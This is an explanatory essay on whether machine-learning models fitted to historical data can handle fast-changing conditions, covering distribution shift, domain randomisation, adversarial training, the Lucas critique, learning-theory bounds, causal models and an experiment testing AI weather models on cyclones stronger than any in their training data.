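# Whether simulation and adversarial training can make AI systems trained on historical data useful in fast-changing environments

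## What it means to train on the past, in simulation and against an adversary

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. An engineer chooses a mathematical function, called a model, and a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match a large set of known cases. Most of those cases are records of past events, such as loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, or X-rays and doctors' diagnoses. Banks, hospitals, shops and carmakers use these models, which work well while new cases resemble old ones. When conditions change, the models can fail badly, often with no obvious sign.

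One response to this weakness is to claim that models trained on historical data are of little use in fast-changing settings unless they also train on wild simulation and against adversaries. Wild simulation means simulated conditions that engineers deliberately vary far beyond anything on record. An adversary here is usually an algorithm that searches for cases the model gets wrong, so that the model can train on them. The claim is easy to find in finance. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) starts from the premise that trading systems often learn well from large volumes of historical data but usually perform worse outside that sample. Lander and Kari went further in a conference talk, *Don’t beat the market; beat the bots*. They fitted automated traders to past data, trained an adversarial network to exploit them in a simulated market, and called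 accuracy scores meaningless for any model whose own pattern recognition an opponent can turn against it. They gave a live demonstration but no controlled comparison.

The claim applies as much to weather forecasts, robots, self-driving cars, demand forecasts, image classifiers, Go programs and software agents as it does to trading. It asserts both that training on records alone leaves a model helpless when conditions change and that simulation can supply what the records lack. The first assertion could be true even if the second is false. Because the claim uses the word "unless", a system that learned only from records and coped anyway would refute it, even if simulation also helped.

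### Fitting a model to the record

Suppose a record holds *n* past cases. Each case pairs an input *x* (a patient's age and blood pressure, say) with an outcome *y* (whether she fell ill). The model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, go by the single symbol θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's prediction for *x* is when the outcome turns out to be *y*. For a quantity such as a price or a distance, the usual loss is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Training then means:

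minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The computer looks for the parameters that make the average error over past cases as small as possible, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, credit this method with tremendous success at finding classifiers that also have low error on new cases from the same source. The restriction to the same source matters a great deal, and it reflects formal limits on what any learner can infer beyond its data.

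A model can also score well on average while doing badly on rare conditions, because a condition that makes up one case in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight. A condition that never occurred gets no weight, so the model's output there depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Osterrieder, 2021), a presentation on synthetic data in finance, notes that fraud data sets contain very few frauds and that some events have hardly any history. Historical records also don't show how the world would have responded to the model's own actions. Trading firms commonly test a strategy by replaying old markets, but as *Towards Realistic Market Simulations* (2021) notes, a replay leaves out the market's response to the strategy's trades.

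### How conditions move away from the record

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of a model's training and those of its use. Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting input *x* together with outcome *y*, and P(y | x) for the probability of *y* given *x*. The same quantity factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The textbook shifts each change one factor and leave its partner alone.

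In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. If age affects risk as it did before, the old data are still accurate but include too few older patients, and adding real or simulated cases from that age range could fix the model.

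In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, but the distribution of cases within each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, flu patients have much the same symptoms in January and July, but flu is more common in January. *Shift Happens* (2021) corrects for this without retraining the model, using only the new frequencies and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability. Suppose a model fitted when 1 per cent of patients had a disease gives one patient a 20 per cent chance of having it. If the share of sick patients rises to 10 per cent, the background odds rise elevenfold. Her odds rise by the same factor, from 0.25 to 2.75, which gives her a 73 per cent chance of having the disease.

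The hard case is regime change, also called concept shift or concept drift, in which the process that generates the data changes, so that P(y | x) changes and the same input leads to a different outcome. In medicine, a revised treatment protocol can cause this. In lending, a common cause is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). Reweighting old cases does not help, because their recorded outcomes are now wrong. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, ranks this as perhaps the most difficult kind of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a predictive model estimates.

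Real changes seldom fit one category. The credit-scoring paper classifies rising wages as covariate shift, but if a salary that once indicated a safe borrower becomes ordinary, the relation between salary and repayment has changed too. The healthcare paper treats such joint shifts as the most realistic kind, and warns that a remedy designed only for changed inputs or only for changed relations cannot handle both.

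The kind of shift also depends on which variables the model is given. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used five tabular data sets to test models on places and years other than those they were trained on. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairings of a training population with a new one, and in at least four-fifths of those pairings the researchers traced most of the fall to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. They suspect that missing variables are the cause. An income model fitted to Californians lost 10.3 percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 once they added a column for how well each person speaks English. They offer this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, but the logic is sound, because a relation that seems to have changed may have depended all along on something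 nobody recorded.

### Training beyond the record

A simulator can produce cases that are missing from historical data. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe it as a program that encodes how a system behaves and computes what it does over time. The output becomes training data. The weakness of this approach is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world. Simulators leave out friction, sensor delay, unusual lighting and much else.

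Domain randomisation answers the gap by refusing to trust any one version of the simulator. The engineer draws its settings at random for each training run, and the computer solves:

minimise over θ: E_ξ∼ρ E_(x,y)∼ξ L(θ, x, y)

Here E means "the average of", ξ is one complete choice of settings, and ρ is the range of settings the engineer draws from, with their odds. The computer minimises average error over many simulated worlds. Robot researchers usually maximise a reward instead, but they average it in the same way. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, taught a robot arm to push a puck across a table while varying 95 settings, including the masses of the arm's parts, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The hope is that reality may look to the model like "just another variation" (Tobin, Fong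 and colleagues, 2017, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*).

What a model learns from varied simulation settings depends on whether those settings affect the right answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) varies settings that don't, such as the texture of an object whose position the model must find, which teaches the model to ignore them. The right action does depend on friction, so a model that ignores it can only learn a compromise across different levels of friction. Peng and colleagues therefore gave their controller a memory of its recent states and actions, from which it could infer how the puck and arm were behaving.

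These training methods all depend on coverage, meaning whether the conditions met in use fall within the range that training reached. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) builds this condition into its mathematics by assuming that one of the simulated environments matches the real one exactly. Engineers cannot check that assumption in advance when the real environment is still changing.

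Averaging over simulators also keeps a fault of averaging over records, in that many easy worlds can outvote a few lethal ones. Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum. In the form that Mądry and colleagues study, the computer solves:

minimise over θ: E_(x,y) max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner step takes each case and looks for the change δ, within a permitted set S, that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those altered cases. For images, S might allow a tiny change to every pixel. The search repeatedly computes which way to nudge each pixel to increase the error, takes a small step in that direction, and brings the change back within S if it has gone outside. Against the strongest attacks tested, the best model for handwritten digits still read more than 89 per cent correctly, and the best model for small colour photographs got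 46 per cent right.

If the worst-case loss is truly low, no change within S can fool the model, but this guarantee does not cover changes outside S. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a robustness guarantee may need assumptions about what an opponent can do (a threat model) that natural distribution shift does not imply. Snow on a road sign, for example, changes an image far more than a faint adjustment to each pixel. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. They write that repeated training on altered cases smooths the boundaries between a model's answers, which makes it less sensitive to shifted inputs in general. That is plausible for covariate shift when the new inputs are close to the old ones, but it cannot help with regime change, where the same input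 now has a different right answer.

The opponent can also work one level up and choose the simulator's settings, leaving individual inputs alone:

minimise over θ: max_ξ∈Ξ E_(x,y)∼ξ L(θ, x, y)

Ξ is the set of settings the opponent can choose from. Domain randomisation requires both the range of settings and the probability of each. Worst-case training requires only the range, so it makes no distinction between a one-in-a-million setting and a common one.

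### Three uses of the word "adversarial"

Engineers use "adversarial" for three techniques that share a two-player structure but have different purposes. Liu and David describe examples of all three in one chapter on simulated data, so it is easy to see why people confuse them.

Worst-case training is the min-max procedure above, in which an opponent makes the task harder to produce a sturdier model. In one example from Liu and David, a simulated robot learns a task while a second learning agent applies disturbances to it.

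A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces synthetic data by training two networks against each other. The generator creates examples, the second network tries to distinguish them from real data, and both improve until the generated examples pass as real. Osterrieder traces the idea to 2014 work by Ian Goodfellow and others. This training rewards the generator for producing data that resembles the historical record. The trade press article *Fake data can help backtesters up to a point* explains that such generators in effect learn the process that produced past data. A GAN trained on calm markets can therefore generate endless new examples of calm markets. A trading model trained on this synthetic data has not necessarily faced an opponent itself.

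A domain-adversarial network is a classifier with a critic attached. The critic predicts from the classifier's internal features which source a case came from, such as a simulator or a camera. Training pushes the classifier towards features that make this prediction fail, so that what it learned from one source carries over to the other. Liu and David mention a robot-grasping system that used the technique to move from simulation to real robots. The method needs examples from the new source before deployment, which need not be labelled. It therefore suits a move to a known environment but does not help with conditions that nobody has yet sampled.

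Self-play means training a system against or among copies of itself, as when a game program improves by playing its earlier versions. Online adaptation is any change to a model or its behaviour after deployment in response to new observations. It does not have to change the model's parameters. Yang and colleagues contrast test-time training, which updates the model on each new case before it predicts, with in-context learning, which leaves the parameters unchanged and puts a few worked examples in the model's input.

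### Stopping a car on ice

A small example shows how the objectives differ. A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards an obstacle. With the brakes at the limit of the tyres' grip, it needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

to stop, where *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ is the friction between tyre and road. At this speed the formula reduces to 20.4/μ metres. A dry road (μ = 0.8) needs about 25 metres, a wet one (0.4) 51, and ice (0.1) 204. The task is to choose how far from the obstacle to begin braking.

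If the record contains only dry roads, a rule fitted to it brakes 25 metres from an obstacle, with almost no error on past cases. On ice, the car barely slows and reaches the obstacle at nearly 19 metres per second.

Now let a simulator draw μ uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9, and fit a rule that cannot sense friction. The single number that minimises squared error is the average of the stopping distances:

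20.4 × (ln 9) / 0.8 ≈ 56 metres

That distance is enough on a wet road but far too short on ice. The rule fails whenever μ is below about 0.36, as it is on a third of the roads in its own simulator. It fails despite perfect coverage because one fixed distance cannot suit roads that need different ones.

The worst-case rule brakes at 204 metres on every road, eight times the distance a dry road needs, but only if the designer's loss counts any collision as worse than any early stop. With squared error, it brakes at about 113 metres, midway between the shortest and longest stopping distances, and the car still collides on ice. The averaging rule would also brake much earlier under a loss that penalised collisions heavily enough, so part of the apparent difference between the training methods comes from the choice of loss.

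A rule that senses slip avoids the compromise. The car can brake lightly, estimate μ from how much the wheels slip, and then brake fully at 25, 51 or 204 metres from the obstacle, as the road requires. It has to measure μ early, because a car that discovers ice only 25 metres from an obstacle cannot stop in time unless it has already slowed to about 7 metres per second.

Now suppose the simulator contains only level roads, and the car meets an icy road that descends at 5 per cent. Gravity offsets half the braking force, so the stopping distance doubles to about 408 metres. Every rule fails, including the one that measures friction correctly.

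| Rule | Dry road | Wet road | Ice | Icy 5% descent, never simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to dry-road records (brakes at 25 m) | stops | hits at 14 m/s | hits at 19 m/s | hits at 19 m/s |
| Average over simulated roads (56 m) | stops, 31 m early | stops, 5 m early | hits at 17 m/s | hits at 19 m/s |
| Worst case, collisions costliest (204 m) | stops, 178 m early | stops, 153 m early | stops | hits at 14 m/s |
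| Senses slip (25, 51 or 204 m) | stops | stops | stops | hits at 14 m/s |

A simulation can leave out an ordinary hazard. Peng and colleagues kept most of their random settings, including friction, fixed throughout each practice run. A car trained the same way would never have practiced stopping on a road that turns to ice halfway through the stop.

Ice is a covariate shift if μ is among the rule's inputs, because the formula still holds and only the value of μ is new. If the rule uses only speed, ice is a regime change, because the stopping distance at 20 metres per second rises from 25 metres to 204. Adding a sensor that measures μ can turn the regime change into a covariate shift.

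### What counts as evidence

A model's score on its training data proves little. A good score on a random tenth of the same record, set aside before training, proves only that the model has not memorised its cases, because that tenth comes from the same conditions as the rest. Evidence that a system copes with change has to come from conditions kept out of training, such as icy roads for a model trained on dry and wet ones, or 2020 sales for a model trained on sales up to 2019. The worst-case rule's clean stop on ice is therefore not evidence that it copes with change, because its simulator included ice.

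The test also needs a comparison model that lacks the remedy but is otherwise identical. If a slip-sensing car with randomised training stops on ice, its success might be due to the training or to the sensor. Telling which requires testing the same car, with the same sensor, without the randomised training.

A fall in accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline, because the new conditions may be harder for any model. Liu and colleagues use relative regret, which is the model's error in the new place divided by the lowest error that any model of the same type could reach there, minus one. A relative regret of zero means that the old model does as well as one fitted to the new place. Chen and colleagues similarly define the sim-to-real gap as the difference between the value of the trained policy and that of the best possible policy for the real environment.

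Tuning can spoil the comparison without anyone noticing. Liu and colleagues ran 22 methods, with 200 configurations each, on every shift they examined. Methods that optimise for the worst case over a set of distributions were sensitive to their configuration, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to the next. They also found that a small validation sample from the new population helped a good deal. But a developer who picks the best of many versions by their scores in the new conditions can no longer call those conditions unseen.

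Simulated tests also have a limit. Trying new settings in the simulator used for training can show whether a model extends beyond its training range, but it doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. The physical trials that Peng and colleagues ran on their robot arm are therefore stronger evidence than more simulated runs would be. Tests on real upheavals avoid this problem, but such events are rare. One pandemic or market crash is a single trial, however many rows of data it produces, and a model that came through it may have been lucky.

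## Why models fitted to the past should fail, and what simulation could add in theory

The best-known argument that models fitted to the past will fail is the Lucas critique, from economics. By the early 1970s economists were using large statistical models, fitted mostly to records from 1947 onwards, to predict what a tax cut or faster growth in the money supply would do. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that these models could not answer such questions, however well they fitted the records.

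### Why a new policy changes the model

The models that Lucas criticised have the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ describes the economy in period *t* (its output, prices and employment), xₜ contains outside influences, including government policies such as tax rates, and εₜ is a random shock. Economists estimate the parameters θ from historical data. To evaluate a policy, they keep θ fixed and run the model forward with a new sequence of tax rates. But θ summarises how households and firms behave, which depends on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and therefore their behaviour and θ.

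Lucas worked through the example of a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated its effect on the assumption that firms regard every tax change as permanent. A government that uses the credit to fight recessions means it to be temporary, and a firm that expects to lose the credit next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas compared a credit that firms believe to be permanent with one that comes often and never lasts. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, the temporary credit raises the stock of machinery that firms want by more, by a factor of

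(2 + 0.14 − 0.15) / (0.14 + 0.15) ≈ 7

The factor is about 4.5 for a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. Lucas thought realistic delays in investment would reduce these figures somewhat, but a forecast that is wrong by a factor of several is useless for setting the credit.

His other famous example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product and cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects demand for that product or general inflation, so they produce more when inflation is unexpectedly high. While average inflation stays steady, an economist who fits a line to the data finds a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then permanently raises average inflation to exploit the trade-off, sellers come to expect it and output returns to its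 trend.

Lucas accepted that fitted models forecast the next few quarters well, provided that economists keep revising θ in light of recent errors, which is a form of online adaptation. But he noted that some policies, such as an openly temporary tax surcharge, make θ jump at once. His argument depends on people who anticipate and respond, so it applies to markets and traffic but gives no reason to distrust a model of storms or friction. How much it matters in a given case is an empirical question. Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts in θ explained much of the simultaneous rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s.

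### A bound on error in new conditions

Learning theory has a more general argument that does not depend on anyone's expectations. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers that answer yes or no, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by somebody else. Write ε_S(h) for the error rate of a classifier *h* in the old conditions (the source) and ε_T(h) for its error rate in the new ones (the target). With probability at least 1 − *p*, every classifier in the chosen class satisfies

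ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/p)) / m] + λ

The source error, ε_S(h), is the only term that ordinary training reduces.

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how far the inputs have moved in ways that classifiers of this type can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs. Engineers can approximate it without knowing any right answers by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more often it succeeds, the larger the divergence. The critic in a domain-adversarial network is trained to make a similar distinction, and training the network against it reduces the divergence.

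The square-root term accounts for sampling error. It decreases with *m*, the number of unlabelled cases from each source, and increases with *v*, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier could achieve across both sets of conditions:

λ = min over h: [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

Covariate shift can raise the divergence while leaving λ small, whereas regime change raises λ. Suppose newsletters make up 20 per cent of email, and readers who used to want them now consider them spam. The messages are the same, so the divergence is zero and no check on unlabelled email would reveal a problem. Any filter that judges by the text alone must misclassify each newsletter either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.2.

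By the definition of λ, every classifier in the class has a target error of at least λ − ε_S(h). A filter that is wrong about 1 per cent of the old email must therefore be wrong about at least 19 per cent of the new, and the closer it fits the old email, the higher its minimum error on the new. Changing the inputs can remove this limit: a filter that also uses the date, or which messages a reader has recently reported, can be right in both periods, just as adding English proficiency repaired much of the Californian income model.

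Unless λ is large, the bound is much less informative. It is an upper limit on the error, so a high value allows for failure but does not imply it. A model might do well on very unfamiliar inputs, and only experiments can show whether a weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its records.

Ben-David and colleagues also studied how a few labelled cases from the new conditions can help. Their learner minimises α times its error on new cases plus (1 − α) times its error on old ones. The penalty for the mismatch between old and new data is then at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ). This penalty vanishes as α approaches 1, but the learner then relies on a tiny sample. In a test that involved classifying opinions as positive or negative, intermediate values of α beat using only old data, only new data, or all cases weighted equally. Labelling new cases is therefore an alternative to simulation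 when conditions change.

### What a simulator can know

A simulator can help if some mechanism stays the same while conditions vary. The formula for braking distance holds on dry tarmac and on ice, so a program that contains it can produce correct cases for roads that no test car ever drove. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use a formalism that makes this precise. A causal model breaks the joint probability of all the variables into separate mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

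P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Πᵢ P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ)

An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged, as when an engineer swaps in icy roads but keeps the physics of tyres and brakes. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone with a correct causal model, one that includes all common causes, can work out the best decision under every such intervention. For small errors in the model, the resulting loss grows in proportion to the error.

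Simulation is limited by the source of its mechanisms. Suppose a company fits a generator to its historical records, samples a million synthetic cases and trains a model on them. If two worlds would have produced identical records but behave differently under conditions nobody has recorded, the fitting procedure yields the same generator in both, and therefore the same trained model. Wherever the right answers differ between the two worlds, that model must be wrong in at least one of them, however many cases the company samples.

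More historical data may not help either. Suppose 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have an infection, and 90 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of the others have a fever. Half of the patients with a fever are then infected, but only about 1 per cent of those without one. The clinic now gives every patient a drug whose only effect is to remove fever. Infection causes fever, so 10 per cent of patients still have an infection. If fever caused infection, the rate would fall to about 1 per cent. Both causal directions fit the original records perfectly, so even a generator that reproduced those records exactly would not show which is right. As Richens and Everitt note, data on two variables generally cannot show which one causes the other. Any doctor could supply the causal direction, but it would have to be added as an assumption.

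Lucas reached the same conclusion about economic simulators, writing that simulations from models fitted to past behaviour "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the consequences of alternative policies. He proposed modelling how people's decisions depend on the policy rule. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* did this with two existing models of the American economy, letting the simulated public adjust its expectations to each rate of money growth. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon had shown that the approach of Lucas and his colleague Sargent was also open to the Lucas critique, and proposed to model the policymakers' choices as well as the public's.

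Simulators of physical systems are more reliable than simulators of human behavior, because friction does not change in response to a forecast. People also learned the laws of mechanics from past data, but that data covered far more varied conditions than any one company's records. Training in a physics simulator gives a model some of the benefit of that wider data. A generator fitted to the company's own data can produce more examples of rare cases, such as unusual frauds, and can combine conditions that appear only separately in the data, assuming they do not interact. It cannot add a mechanism that is in neither the data nor the designer's assumptions.

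### Why robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the opposite direction. If an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal) copes with a large enough set of shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model. The model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and for agents that fall slightly short of optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

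The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in three, and a researcher wants to know what chance it assigns to rain on an ordinary day. She tells the agent that she will leave the weather alone with probability *q* and otherwise prevent rain, so the chance of rain is now *q* times its ordinary value. She then lowers *q* until the agent stops carrying the umbrella. If it stops at *q* = 0.5, the agent is behaving as if the ordinary chance were two in three. She can repeat the test while forcing a barometer to read low. If the switching point does not move, the agent is behaving as if the barometer had no effect on rain. With enough such tests she can recover the whole causal diagram and its probabilities.

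The theorem holds under strong conditions. The agent has to do well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which set or remap a variable without reference to the others, and in the ideal case it knows which intervention has taken place. Its decision must not alter the part of the world that determines its payoff. Forecasting and classification meet this condition, but a robot that moves objects or a trader whose orders move prices does not. The best decision must also differ between some circumstances, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The theorem does not cover a measure-zero set of finely tuned environments or shifts that introduce a new variable.

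A follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), extends this kind of argument to agents that pursue goals over time. It also shows that the argument does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate result, because they can behave optimally without learning how their actions change the world.

The theorem partly supports the claim that models need wild simulation, because the joint distribution of the recorded variables is not enough for robustness against every shift. But an agent may get its causal knowledge from experiments, from records of several different regimes, or from a designer who already knows which variables cause which. The correction for flu season, for example, needs no simulator, because it relies on the knowledge that illness causes symptoms. The theorem also does not apply to a system that has to handle only two or three kinds of shift.

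### When randomised simulation transfers

Domain randomisation requires much less than a full causal model, and Chen and colleagues worked out when it should succeed. They assume that the real environment is one of the simulated ones and that training finds the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions, for the randomised simulator as a whole. Under these assumptions, they bound that policy's sim-to-real gap.

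To illustrate the argument, suppose there are ten simulators and some policy scores at most five points below the best possible score in each. Its total shortfall is at most 50 points. Domain randomisation picks the policy with the best average score, so that policy's total shortfall is also at most 50. Even if all of it falls on the one simulator that matches reality, the policy scores at most 50 points below the best possible there. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of simulators grows. By the same reasoning, a policy trained to minimise its largest shortfall would score at most five points below the best possible, which is a theoretical argument for worst-case training.

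Chen and colleagues show that a policy can have a small shortfall in every simulator. Theirs uses its first steps to work out which simulator it is in, then acts as the best policy for that simulator would. When the simulators differ clearly, the total shortfall grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of steps, *H*. When some are hard to tell apart, it grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so a task 100 times longer has a shortfall about ten times larger, or about a tenth as much per step. They also prove that no policy can do better than square-root growth in general. The policy needs a memory to identify its simulator, like the one Peng and colleagues gave their robot arm.

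They also require that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average, a condition that matters a great deal for safety. A robot arm can usually move back to where it started, but a car that has hit a wall cannot. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to *H*, the worst possible rate.

Simulators in practice draw friction and damping from continuous ranges, so they contain infinitely many environments. The main part of the bound is then divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real environment. The bound also requires the policy to perform similarly in environments that are close together. If an engineer doubles the range of each of ten independent settings, the share of simulated environments near the real one falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and the guarantee loosens by at least as much. The bound is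 only an upper limit, and actual performance may fall far less, but the theory does not support the idea that wider ranges are always better.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) addresses this drawback by fitting the probability of each simulator setting to real data before training begins. Its introduction reports that earlier methods of this type transferred better than hand-tuned ranges. The approach makes sense for a robot whose surroundings will stay the same, but when a regime change is likely, it concentrates training on conditions that may soon disappear.

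Two recent papers expose further gaps in the theory. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy still breaks a safety limit. The more rewarding of two actions stays within the limit in simulation but slightly exceeds it in reality, and randomised training always chooses that action. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a cart that balances a pole, notes that all the bounds its authors know of assume at least a finite set of actions. Most robot controllers choose from a continuous range, such as any voltage between two limits.

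### Hazards that nobody listed

All of these guarantees require somebody to define the set of possible conditions first. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that this requirement is the real weakness. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where we can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from uncertainty, where we cannot. Knightian uncertainty includes events that nobody has thought of.

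Lehman and colleagues mainly criticise reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Its standard mathematics assumes that the world in which the system is used matches the one in which it was trained and will not change. Future rewards count for less the further away they are, so distant catastrophes barely affect what the system learns. Each practice run is independent, so wear on a robot's motors does not carry over to the next. Domain randomisation and adversarial training relax some of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues object that this "anticipate-and-train" approach leaves the experimenter to guess which variations will matter.

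One of their examples is a system that learns to pick mushrooms by the size and thickness of the cap. When an unknown species has measurements like those of edible ones, the system classifies it as edible. A sensible forager would leave it alone, because skipping a meal does little harm and a poisonous mushroom may kill. They also argue that optimising against listed risks can make a system more fragile to unlisted ones. Before the 2007 mortgage crisis, for example, lenders optimised against models that assumed defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated.

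That can happen, but it depends on how the system prepares. The example of an aeroplane with spare fuel shows that a general reserve helps in emergencies nobody listed. Similarly, the car that always braked for ice still hit the obstacle on the unsimulated icy descent, but at 14 metres per second instead of 19. Preparing for known hazards can give some protection against unknown ones when it adds slack, but can remove protection when it trims slack to improve the expected score.

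Lehman and colleagues base their alternative, "diversify-and-filter", on biological evolution, which maintains many different ways of living while events eliminate those that fail. Zebra mussels, for example, travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived in waters their ancestors had never lived in. For machine learning, Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies on ordinary conditions and discarding those that fail on unusual test cases. They also suggest simulating ecosystems whose inhabitants keep creating new problems for one another, and training competing language models on text in the order people wrote it, so that the models face cultural change as it happened. They also propose a more immediate step, having language models write new kinds of training environment, but acknowledge that this is still anticipate-and-train.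 They offer these ideas as research directions and report no experiments.

Lehman and colleagues quote Milton Friedman's objection that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, but the difficulty lies with events that nobody has conceived. A stronger objection is that very broad training leaves few new kinds of situation. They concede that large language models do well in many open-ended settings and that everyday competence may not require any special handling of the unknown. They counter with these models' failures, including their long struggle with the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. That example was already weakening when they wrote, since they say the puzzles had stymied language models only "until recently" and cite a 2024 report of a breakthrough score by OpenAI's o3 model. Still, the score is weak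 evidence that such models can cope with real surprises, because a new puzzle in a familiar format is not a new kind of situation.

Evolution is also a less encouraging model than the mussels suggest. It filters by killing, which is acceptable for policies in a simulator but not for cars on a road, and a simulator can test policies only against surprises that its designers or the agents inside it produce. Past survival does not guarantee survival under new conditions. The trilobites, which the paper cites as an example, had a way of life that worked for more than 200 million years before better-adapted predators helped drive them extinct.

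## AI weather models and storms stronger than any in their records

Weather is a favourable case for a model fitted to the past. A storm does not change course because it was forecast, so the Lucas critique does not apply, and the physics of air and water stays the same. A cyclone stronger than any on record is close to a pure covariate shift, because the input is new but the same process still turns today's weather into tomorrow's. Whether a model trained only on weaker storms can forecast such a cyclone depends on how much of that process it learned from them.

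### Learning to step the atmosphere forward

Traditional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of fluid motion and heat on a grid covering the globe. Most AI weather models learn from reanalysis instead of using these equations. Reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather in which a physics model fills the gaps between observations. AI weather models usually use ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and typically train on about 40 years of it, starting in 1979.

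FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from Nvidia, describes the atmosphere at one moment by 20 quantities, such as wind and pressure, at points a quarter of a degree apart. It learns a function M that takes the state x at time *t* and returns the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its output matches the reanalysis for the same time as closely as possible. For a five-day forecast, the model runs 20 times, taking each output as its next input. Such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best numerical models and have outperformed them on global weather forecasts up to ten days ahead, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

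Because reanalysis data is produced partly by a physics model, an AI weather model trained on it learns indirectly from a simulator, even if it never trains in one. So when such a model predicts unusual weather well, that is slightly weaker evidence for learning from records alone than it seems.

### An experiment that hid the strongest storms

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it. Waiting for one would provide only one test, so Sun and colleagues used real storms as stand-ins by removing storms like them from the training data.

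The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is normally about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa) and falls as a cyclone strengthens. Their cut-off was 988 hPa, which in ERA5 corresponds roughly to Category 3, the lowest of the five hurricane categories that counts as major. They deleted every global snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below that value, which removed a quarter of the data. They also built a control set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping every major cyclone, and two more sets that each left out the strong storms of only one ocean.

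| Training set | What it leaves out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | a quarter of the snapshots, none with a major cyclone | fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| No strong cyclones | all snapshots with Category 3 to 5 cyclones, also a quarter | pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | those snapshots only | Pacific storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
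| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | those snapshots only | Atlantic storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

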